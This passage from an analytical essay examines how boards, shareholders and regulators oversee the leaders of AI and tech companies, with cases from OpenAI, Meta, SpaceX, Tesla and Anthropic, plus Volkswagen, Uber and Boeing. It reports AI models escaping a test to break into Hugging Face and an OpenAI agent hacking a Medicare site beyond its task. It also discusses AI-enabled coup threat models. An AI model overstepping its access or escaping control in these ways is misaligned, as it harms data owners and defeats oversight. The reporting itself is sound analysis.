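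It also helps if outsiders can check the reason for a removal, because staff and investors then rely less on the directors' word. Kalanick's critics could point to an investigation and Neumann's to a prospectus. Jenter and Lewellen found a similar rise in departures around corporate misconduct. A clear breach of the rules can end a tenure quickly. Brian Crutcher resigned from Texas Instruments in July 2018 for violating its code of conduct, after less than seven weeks as chief executive. But Huang's first departure also involved a code of conduct, and he returned after eleven days, so a good reason may not be enough when investors badly want the leader back.

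Directors are also more likely to remove a leader if they joined the board before the leader arrived, and the removal is more likely to last if there is no one company that most employees could move to together. The evidence on employees is weaker because it comes from only a few cases.

Most of the statistics concern leaders whose companies were doing badly. Altman and Huang ran two of the most successful companies in the world, and chief executives of such companies are hardly ever dismissed for poor performance. A board that wanted to dismiss an AI company's leader for taking risks with a popular product would probably have to do so while profits or valuations were rising. It would have to persuade investors to give up a leader who was making them rich, and the statistics offer little evidence that it could.

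## How leaders choose their overseers and change the rules

A leader who has already decided who sits on the board, or what its rules are, may never face a vote on dismissal. According to one influential reading of events at OpenAI, Altman was trying to gain this kind of control in the autumn of 2023, and his directors dismissed him before he succeeded.

### Six seats at OpenAI

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, which had no shareholders, were its only members under the bylaws attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with the state of California. Only members could elect or remove directors. A majority could do either at any time without giving a reason, and could act by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting. Anyone with the support of most directors could therefore decide who would sit on the board.

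Those bylaws allowed at most seven directors. OpenAI had nine at the start of 2023, so it must have amended at least that clause. The calculation below assumes that it didn't change the voting rules. Three of the nine directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, worked for the company. Three of the outsiders left that year, Reid Hoffman in January, Zilis in March and Will Hurd in July, according to a Wired article carried by AIPressRoom. Nobody replaced them, so the employees' share of the board rose from a third to a half.

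In October, Toner co-wrote an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded her for it. The New Yorker later reported that he approached other directors one at a time about replacing her. According to the magazine, when they compared notes, some felt he had misrepresented them as supporting her removal. A person familiar with Altman's view told the magazine that he admitted to being "ham-fisted" but had not tried to manipulate the board.

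The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks the paper was a pretext. In a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2023), Gwern argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman "a temporary majority", which he could have used to appoint one new director and then more. The table shows how this would have worked if Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman.

| Stage | Directors | Votes needed | Votes on Altman's side |
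|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Toner leaves | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| First ally joins | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Second ally joins | 7 | 4 | 5 |

With six directors, neither half of the board could appoint anyone without support from the other. If Toner left, Altman's side would have a majority of the remaining five and could appoint whomever it liked, and after two appointments it would no longer need Sutskever. Removing Toner was the difficult step, because it took four votes, including one from McCauley or D'Angelo. Altman could avoid a vote if he persuaded her to resign.

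This is an interpretation, because Gwern infers Altman's plan mainly from what the votes would have allowed. It also depends on how Sutskever would have voted. If he had joined the two remaining outsiders, Altman would have had two votes out of five, and his opponents could have chosen the new directors. But the outside directors could make the same calculation, and they could worry about Altman's intentions without being certain of them.

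This reading does not easily explain why the four directors dismissed Altman instead of using the same tactic themselves. If they had elected one more director who shared their view, the outsiders would have had four votes out of seven without Sutskever. They could then have taken their time choosing a successor, and Sutskever's reversal three days after the dismissal would have mattered much less. Adding a director first would probably have been less risky than what they did, although Altman would have learned from the appointment that he had lost Sutskever's support, and the directors would have needed a suitable candidate who could keep a secret.

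### The directors whom Altman proposed

Altman had no vote in choosing OpenAI's new board, but he helped to select its members. On 21 November 2023, while he was still negotiating his return, he discussed candidates by text message with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. GeekWire reports that by the evening Altman had proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not as a director. Smith thought Summers "so mercurial" that the choice was too risky. Altman replied that he disliked the deal too but wanted to save the company, and he asked whether Microsoft could accept it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night. A few hours later, OpenAI announced a board made up of the three people Altman had proposed.

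The messages read like a negotiation. The old directors still had the legal right to appoint new directors, and they won some concessions, but the candidates had to be acceptable to Altman, whom they would supervise, and to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella in court why none of the people he had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella answered that he did not think safety was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from blowing up.

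Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. According to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024), Microsoft was confident in OpenAI's direction and no longer thought the seat necessary.

By May 2026 the nonprofit's eight-member board consisted of Altman, D'Angelo and six people who had joined since Altman became chief executive. By Coles and colleagues' measure, 75% of the board was co-opted, well above the average in their sample. The measure is based only on when directors joined. Paul Nakasone, one of the six, is a retired general who does not owe his career to Altman. But the studies of ordinary companies suggest that boards like this are slower to act when things go wrong.

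### Ten votes for one share

In a company with shareholders, a leader can control board appointments by holding most of the votes, and supervoting shares make this possible with a much smaller stake. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 20 of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns 80, with one vote each. The founder has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%. If the company then raises money by selling another 80 ordinary shares, the founder's stake falls to 11% but still carries 56% of the votes.

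In general, a founder who owns a fraction f of all the shares, with k votes each, has this share of the votes:

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

This is more than half when f is greater than 1/(k + 1). With ten votes per share, the founder needs just over 9% of the company.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, owns about 13% of the company but controls about 60% of the votes. In May 2026 other shareholders proposed giving every share one vote. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 1.31 billion votes in favour and 3.65 billion against, so the proposal failed with 26.5%. The newsletter *Meta AGM Results* calculated that, excluding Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes against, 85.2% of votes were in favour. Without his votes, the director John Elkann would have had only 44.6% support. Shareholders also asked Meta to publish its results separately for each class of share, which would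 have made such calculations unnecessary. That proposal failed too, although nearly two-thirds of the votes other than Zuckerberg's supported it.

Musk has gone further at SpaceX, his rocket company, which bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in June. Fortune (2026) put his share of the votes after the sale at about 82.4%. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for the sale, the holders of its ten-vote Class B shares also elect 51% of the directors alone, and they keep this right as long as any Class B share exists. Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman, and only the Class B holders can remove him from the board or these positions. He owns 93.6% of the Class B shares, according to *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026), so nobody can remove him without his vote.

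The clause on removal is unusual even among companies with powerful founders. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, told Wang and Binnie that boards normally decide whether to remove a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. Eldon Klaassen had that power at Allegro, but the directors fired him before he used it, which SpaceX's directors cannot do to their chief executive.

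The founders of both companies therefore have formal authority that largely matches their practical power. Meta's directors could still vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could replace them soon afterwards. Both founders can still face outside pressure, as Adam Neumann did when WeWork ran short of cash, even though he held most of its votes. SpaceX owed $29 billion in March 2026, and its lenders can demand early repayment if it breaks the terms of its loans. Its engineers can also resign. But neither the lenders nor the engineers have a duty to consider whether SpaceX's AI models are safe.

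### A nonprofit with one member

Oliver Habryka discovered by accident that he had a similar power over Lightcone Infrastructure, the much smaller nonprofit he runs. Its board consists of Habryka and two directors he appointed. He had told them that they could dismiss him, and he had believed it.

In an online discussion, a user described Lightcone as an organisation controlled by one person. Habryka replied by quoting a clause in the bylaws that made the directors the members, almost word for word the rule OpenAI had in 2017. The user pointed out that, according to the beginning of the sentence, this happened only if the existing member died, resigned or became incapacitated without a successor. Until then Habryka was apparently the sole member, and the sole member could remove any director. The board could dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace the board and have the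 new one rehire him.

Habryka was surprised, thanked the user and said he would check the position and correct it if necessary. He thought he could do this by making the other two directors members as well, and wondered whether his written assurances to them might already have some legal force. The case is useful because it involved no plot or dispute. Three people had agreed in good faith that the board was in charge, and none of them had noticed half a sentence that would probably have decided any serious conflict between them. Directors who rely on a right of dismissal should therefore check who can dismiss them.

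### The case for founder control

Founders have a serious argument for keeping this much power. Shareholders in a listed company can sell at any time, and many judge managers by the next few quarters. A new rocket or AI system may lose money for years before anyone can tell whether it was a good idea. SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 and warned investors that it might put long-term growth ahead of near-term results. If impatient shareholders could remove a chief executive, the executive would be tempted to drop the projects outsiders understand least, even if they were the best ones.

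Aghion and Tirole's model supports part of this argument, because a founder whom nobody can overrule has more reason to work on proposals and less reason to withhold information from the board. Founders also usually know the business better than any director, and often have most of their wealth invested in it.

Facebook, now Meta, is the favourite example. Yahoo offered about $1 billion for it in 2006. Peter Thiel, a board member, later recalled that he and another director had leaned towards accepting. Zuckerberg refused, and twenty years later the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

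Founder control could also protect safety. A founder with most of the votes could hold back a profitable but dangerous model for a year, and investors could not install someone more willing to release it. By contrast, Nvidia's board, which answers to ordinary shareholders, reinstated Huang eleven days after announcing his resignation, following a bad week for the shares. Founders do not necessarily deceive investors about their control, either. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that buyers of its shares would have almost no say.

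The argument for founder control is strongest when the founder needs protection from impatient investors, but the same votes also protect the founder from a director who thinks a product is unsafe. Nobody can write a voting rule that shields only founders with good judgement. The Facebook example is also chosen with hindsight, because Neumann had a voting majority and a long-term vision too.

One compromise is to let the extra votes expire. *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, the proposal published by PRI, suggested phasing them out within seven years or another period that the board could justify. This would protect a young company while its plans are hardest to judge, and later let shareholders decide whether the founder still deserves their trust. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) complained to SpaceX that Class B holders' right to elect most of the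 board has no expiry date. But an expiry date would help less with AI, because the most dangerous decisions may come well within seven years.

### Musk's influence over Tesla's board

Musk has asked for less control at Tesla. In early 2024, when he had about 13% of its votes, he wrote that he wanted about 25%, "Enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", as quoted in *Elon Musk's Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). At the end of January 2024, a Delaware judge found that he had controlled one of the most important decisions in Tesla's history with less than 25% of the votes.

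The case, *Tornetta v. Musk*, concerned a 2018 pay deal that gave Musk share options worth up to $55.8 billion if Tesla met a series of targets. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued. Musk held 21.9% of the company when the board approved the deal, so other shareholders could easily have outvoted him. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick still ruled that he had controlled Tesla for the purposes of the deal. She relied on the sort of evidence that an observer can gather before a dispute. Musk had proposed the terms and largely set the timetable. Directors responsible for bargaining with him were old friends or had made fortunes by investing in his companies. Tesla's top lawyer, who helped run the process, had once handled Musk's divorce.

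Tesla's shareholders had approved the deal, but the company had told them that the directors negotiating it were independent. McCormick therefore gave the vote little weight and required the defendants to prove that the deal was fair. She found that they had not done so and cancelled the deal. Shareholders approved the same deal again in June 2024, but in December she refused to change her decision.

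On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's options. The justices reasoned that cancelling the deal left him unpaid for six years of work, and that a court should not cancel a deal when it cannot return both sides to where they began. They awarded Tornetta $1 in damages. They disagreed about whether McCormick had been right about the deal itself and left that question unsettled. Her account of how a shareholder with a fifth of the votes dominated a board therefore still stands as a trial judge's findings.

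### Changing the law that applies

The rules also changed while the appeal was under way. Tesla's shareholders voted in June 2024 to move the company's legal home from Delaware to Texas. In March 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed the state's definition of a controlling shareholder. A person who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board now meets the definition only by holding at least a third of the votes and having power over the company's management. Musk's 21.9% would have been below that threshold.

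Texas passed a law in the same year that lets a listed company stop small shareholders from suing its directors on its behalf. SpaceX, also a Texas company, took full advantage of the law, so only shareholders who together own at least 3% of the company can bring such a case. At the price of the June offering, 3% was worth about $53 billion. Shareholders need the same stake to put most kinds of proposal to a vote, and must also ask the holders of two-thirds of the votes for their support. A federal court has already enforced a similar limit on lawsuits at another Texas company. Tornetta owned nine shares, too few for his case to have reached trial under such a limit.

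Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted in *Forget 'TechnoKing'*, argues that Musk is destroying shareholders' three strongest means of control over a chief executive, including voting. Even a leader who outvotes the other shareholders has to explain himself in court if one of them sues, as Musk had to in Delaware. The new limits make such a lawsuit much less likely.

### Promises that a company can take back

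A company can change its own rules without a legislature. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it began requiring the votes of two-thirds of the business's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). On a board with seven such directors, a chief executive would need three supporters to keep the job, instead of the four needed under a simple majority rule.

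Voluntary safety policies are even easier to change, because they usually give outsiders no rights. In its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were not ready for them, whether or not other developers paused too. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unilateral commitment.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer study the most advanced models or influence how others treat them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In 2023 the company had hoped its example would lead to similar rules across the industry and eventually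 to laws, but governments had done much less than it expected. It had also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to publish regular reports on risk and a plan for improving safety. It still says it would delay development if it were leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

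Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had read a draft of the new policy. He told Time that he understood the change but saw it as a sign that safety methods were not keeping up with the technology. Under the old policy, a model that reached a certain level of ability could trigger a halt. Painter feared that without such thresholds, the danger might grow gradually without any single moment prompting a warning.

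The argument from competition is also awkward because Anthropic already had strong rivals in 2023, when it made the promise, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. However, Anthropic had never claimed that the policy was permanent, and it had already written in an earlier version that it might relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. It also announced the change openly and gave its reasons. Those reasons may well be right, and a company would not obviously be safer for keeping a promise it had come to think harmful.

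But Anthropic decided for itself whether the change was justified. Under the earlier policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy proposed any changes, and the board approved them after consulting the company's trust. The leader whom the rule was meant to restrain could therefore propose removing it, and nobody outside the company had to agree. If the promise had been in a statute or a contract with an outside body, Anthropic would have had to convince somebody who did not stand to gain from the change.

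## Why regulators with legal powers can still be outmanoeuvred

Companies cannot repeal laws as they can withdraw their own promises. Regulators are also harder to intimidate than directors, because a company's staff and investors cannot force them out within days. But a regulator oversees many companies from outside, so it depends even more than a board on what they choose to report. It also has fewer experts than they do and must follow procedures that take months or years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

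Companies can also put pressure on governments by threatening to leave. In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept a rule that required fingerprint checks for drivers, although Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million on a campaign to replace it. Two days later, both companies withdrew their popular services from the city. They found allies in the Texas legislature, which overrode Austin's rules in 2017, and both companies came back.

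A company's threat to leave a market is less convincing when the market is large. In May 2023 Altman suggested that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said the company had no plans to leave.

### Regulatory capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and benefits most from it. His main example was protection from new competitors. America's Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new airline start flying the major routes since its creation in 1938. Economists now call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

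According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler's explanation drew on Mancur Olson's idea that small groups organise more easily than large ones. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers $5 each and brings five companies $8 million each. The customers lose $50 million in total, more than the $40 million the companies gain. But no customer will study a draft rule to save $5, whereas each company can afford to hire lobbyists, support election campaigns and offer officials future jobs. As a result, officials hear almost entirely from the companies.

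Critics think Stigler claimed too much, and another article in ProMarket puts this first among five weaknesses in his paper. Airlines themselves soon became a counterexample when Congress began to deregulate fares and routes in 1978, even though most large airlines had opposed it. Sam Peltzman, an economist who accepts much of Stigler's theory, argues more moderately that a rule can improve health or safety overall and still protect large companies, because small ones find it harder to pay for compliance (reported in Conversable Economist, 2022). Drug companies, for example, must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which is expensive for a small innovator.

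Capture is also hard to prove. When a regulator agrees with a company, it may have been captured, or the company may be right. AI companies also disagree about how they should be regulated. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that the company gave this money to a group backing candidates who want safety rules, while a rival group, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who want lighter regulation. Stigler's argument still applies to the details of a law, which interest the companies far more than they interest voters.

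### When a fine is large enough to deter

A company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

pF > G

where p is the probability that the regulator detects and punishes a violation, F is the fine and G is what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a company would gain $1 billion by skipping a safety step and releasing its model before a rival's.

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. If a company gained $1 billion by breaking the law once, it would still be $999 million better off after paying the maximum penalty, even if the state were certain to catch it. The state would have to prove a thousand separate violations to cancel the gain.

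The AI Act is much tougher. It caps fines for makers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which deters a violation that would gain the company $1 billion only if the chance of detection is above two-thirds. If turnover is below about $33 billion, the maximum fine is smaller than the gain, so even certain detection would not deter the company.

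This calculation assumes that the company keeps the $1 billion when the regulator catches it. If it loses the gain as well, perhaps because the regulator orders it to withdraw the model, the fine deters when

p > G / (G + F)

| Largest fine | Detection needed if the company keeps the gain | Detection needed if it also loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Impossible | 99.9% |
| $100 million | Impossible | 91% |
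| $1.5 billion | 67% | 40% |
| $5 billion | 20% | 17% |

An order to stop therefore adds a lot to a moderate fine, but it adds little to a tiny one unless detection is almost certain.

The calculation leaves out lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, which can cost more than the fine. It also treats the company as one person, when the executive who takes the risk may earn a bonus if it pays off and the shareholders pay the fine if it does not. For a similar reason, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes him as saying that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough".

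### Volkswagen, Uber and Boeing

The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the fine, and a company can lower that chance. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. About 590,000 of its cars in the United States and 11 million worldwide had the software. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

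Official tests missed Volkswagen's cheating for years. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, on a budget of less than $100,000, drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Two were Volkswagens, and one of them emitted up to 35 times the legal limit. After the results came out in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that did not fix the excess emissions. It confessed in September 2015, after federal and Californian regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation.

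Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion in the United States, but by 2020 the emissions scandal had cost it more than €30 billion, including compensation and buying back cars. The company either did not foresee these costs or thought it was very unlikely to be caught.

Uber used a tool called Greyball to evade individual inspectors. The company identified users it suspected of being officials trying to catch its drivers, and its app showed them imaginary cars or refused their ride requests. In Portland, Oregon, where Uber began operating without permission in December 2014, the city later found that the company had tagged 17 accounts and refused 29 ride requests from enforcement officers. An inspector who could not get a ride had no obvious reason to suspect a special version of the app, since there might have been no cars nearby.

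Greyball became public in March 2017, when four current and former employees described it to the New York Times. Uber first defended the tool as protection against people who broke its terms of service, including some who meant to harm drivers. Five days later, the company promised to stop using it against officials.

Boeing's own employees did much of the inspecting of its aircraft, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' engineers check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. For the 737 MAX, the FAA eventually delegated 79 of 91 certification plans to Boeing. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked in this system, overseen by just over 40 FAA staff. Some delegation is hard to avoid, because the people who know a new aircraft best are usually its designers.

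The MAX had new software that could repeatedly push the plane's nose down if a single sensor was faulty. Boeing made the software more powerful late in development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots must learn did not know this. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people and exposed the problem. After the first, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix. The agency already had the legal power to ground the aircraft and knew the estimated risk, so ignorance cannot explain the whole failure.

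In all three cases, the evidence came from outside normal inspections. Researchers tested Volkswagen's cars without using the official test, Uber's employees talked to a newspaper, and Boeing's aircraft crashed. Protecting employees who report wrongdoing and giving outsiders access to companies' systems are two ways to make detection more likely without waiting for an accident.

### Who can stop an AI model

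Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had some of the strongest legal powers over AI developers anywhere. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and request access to it. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Office can order the company to reduce that risk. Where necessary, it can also restrict or withdraw the model. But companies do not need its approval before they release a model.

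The AI Office has begun to use its powers but is short of staff. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders (2026) in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, which also predicts that enforcement will depend mainly on complaints until the team grows.

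The office also depends on companies to tell it what has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by the Chinese business news service Yicai (高, 2026).

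California's powers are narrower. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to the appropriate authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for penalties, but the law gives no official the power to block a release. It also did not create a specialist AI regulator to check what the companies report.

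The US government has no general power to license AI models, but it stopped two of them by using export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the company disabled both models for all its customers. Anthropic called the order disproportionate but obeyed it, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

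Washington got its way immediately, without a specialist AI law or a large team of evaluators. Its legal order was clear, and the company could comply by switching something off. The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a model, but much weaker evidence that it can judge which models are dangerous enough to warrant it.

### A break-in that took three months to reach the government

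On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, using emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent hacked into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

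The delay had three parts:

- OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team found it while reviewing billions of earlier runs.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the site, on 10 September, 29 days later.
- The prime minister's office and the government's main cybersecurity and AI safety officials learned of it nine days after the email.

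The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, so nobody read it until the following afternoon. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met Altman earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach. Altman may not have known about it.

A legal duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have removed most of the 29 days after discovery, but none of the 54 days before it, which depended on how closely OpenAI watched its own agents. The government apparently noticed nothing wrong with its own website until the email arrived. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident might not have covered the breach, because it mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic risk. A reporting law can therefore leave out minor incidents that would warn a regulator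 of a worse one.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy effects minor but announced a new regulator. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), developers will have to report incidents rapidly, maintain security controls and allow independent evaluation, or face significant penalties. Bot Mutiny's November report adds that the government plans to introduce the law only in 2027, and that OpenAI will face no criminal penalty for the June breach. Officials are also considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

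### The bills before Congress

The main American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with stricter duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The lighter duties for small companies partly address Peltzman's worry that safety rules protect big ones. Another House bill, unveiled the same day, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026).

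In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune, were working on a third bill. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said only this bill had a chance before 2027. The senators were close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report summarised by Newsquawk. If that is right, a company the bill would regulate was able to delay it without a vote.

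On 10 June Anthropic published a proposed framework that would let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). It also proposed that federal law override state law only narrowly, with any ambiguity resolved in the states' favour (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later the government ordered the company to cut off foreign users.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft was much more protective of developers, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological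 weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI policy, sets out the objections in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026). He notes that the court would give no special weight to the expertise of the department or independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft did not tell it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

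The draft would also make it harder for a regulator to get information. Evaluators could certify themselves, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it to the department within 72 hours, but a developer could avoid hiring anyone likely to investigate thoroughly. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override the main state laws on advanced AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

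A reasonable argument for involving a court is that officials who can switch off a product without explaining themselves can use that power to punish a company they dislike or to extract favours from it. Hashim himself calls the draft the work of a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch". He also thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its rules on security and on models that escape control.

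But a law could protect against abuse with a lower barrier, by letting officials suspend a model for a few days and then making them justify the suspension to a judge. This would suit an imminent danger much better than a lawsuit that has to succeed before anything happens. Fear of an unpredictable government also doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other problems. The leak let Anthropic's critics object before the bill had a sponsor. Under Stigler's theory, industry influence should be greatest at this stage, when few people outside Congress and the companies know what a draft contains.

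### When regulators have forced changes

Regulators have often made powerful companies change what they do. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The FAA, despite its earlier failures, grounded the 737 MAX for twenty months, until Boeing had changed the software and pilots' training.

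These regulators had leverage because delay hurt the company, though they were not necessarily better informed than the others. Every week without ChatGPT in Italy or a certificate for the MAX cost OpenAI or Boeing money, so each company had a reason to produce evidence quickly. Volkswagen was in the same position when it confessed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won conditions from OpenAI in 2025, when it needed them not to oppose its restructuring. A company that can keep selling during an investigation has a reason to delay, and a well-funded legal team can make the investigation last for years.

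A fine alone puts less pressure on a rich company than on a poorer one. In July 2026 the EU fined Google $1 billion for breaking its antitrust rules, according to a video published with *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024, so the fine equalled about a day's revenue.

Requiring approval before every release would give AI regulators the stronger position, but it would delay harmless and useful models along with dangerous ones and give large developers a new way to keep out small competitors. Regulators would also need far more staff. If 36 people had to approve every new model, they would soon face pressure to let the companies check themselves, as the FAA let Boeing do.

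## How capable AI shifts power between leaders, staff and overseers

Even a dictator needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to administer them and workers to keep the economy going. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, gave an example from Ghana in the podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, on AXRP. A military government there became very unpopular and handed power back to a more democratic government because the officers could not run the country without the rest of society.

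Davidson also drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over expectations. Most soldiers want to avoid bloodshed and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, a minority can succeed even when most of the army preferred the old government. OpenAI's staff had a similar coordination problem in 2023, and each of them could see from the letter with 747 names which side was winning.

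Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could free leaders from having to depend on other people. The paper is mainly about seizing control of a country, but much of the danger it describes would begin inside an AI company.

### Three ways to need fewer people

One danger is an AI workforce that obeys a single person. A leader has to earn human employees' loyalty and can lose it, whereas an AI system's behaviour depends on its training. Forethought's researchers imagine a company that trains a system to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for further ethical limits, but management argues successfully that these would harm productivity, so the system will carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because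 a chief executive may want obedient software simply to get more done.

The researchers do not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because developers will face pressure to make them respect the law and ethical norms. But these standards can conflict with each other and with orders, and specifying in advance what a system should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal is hard. A company would face the same problem on a smaller scale if its board and a dismissed chief executive both claimed to be in charge.

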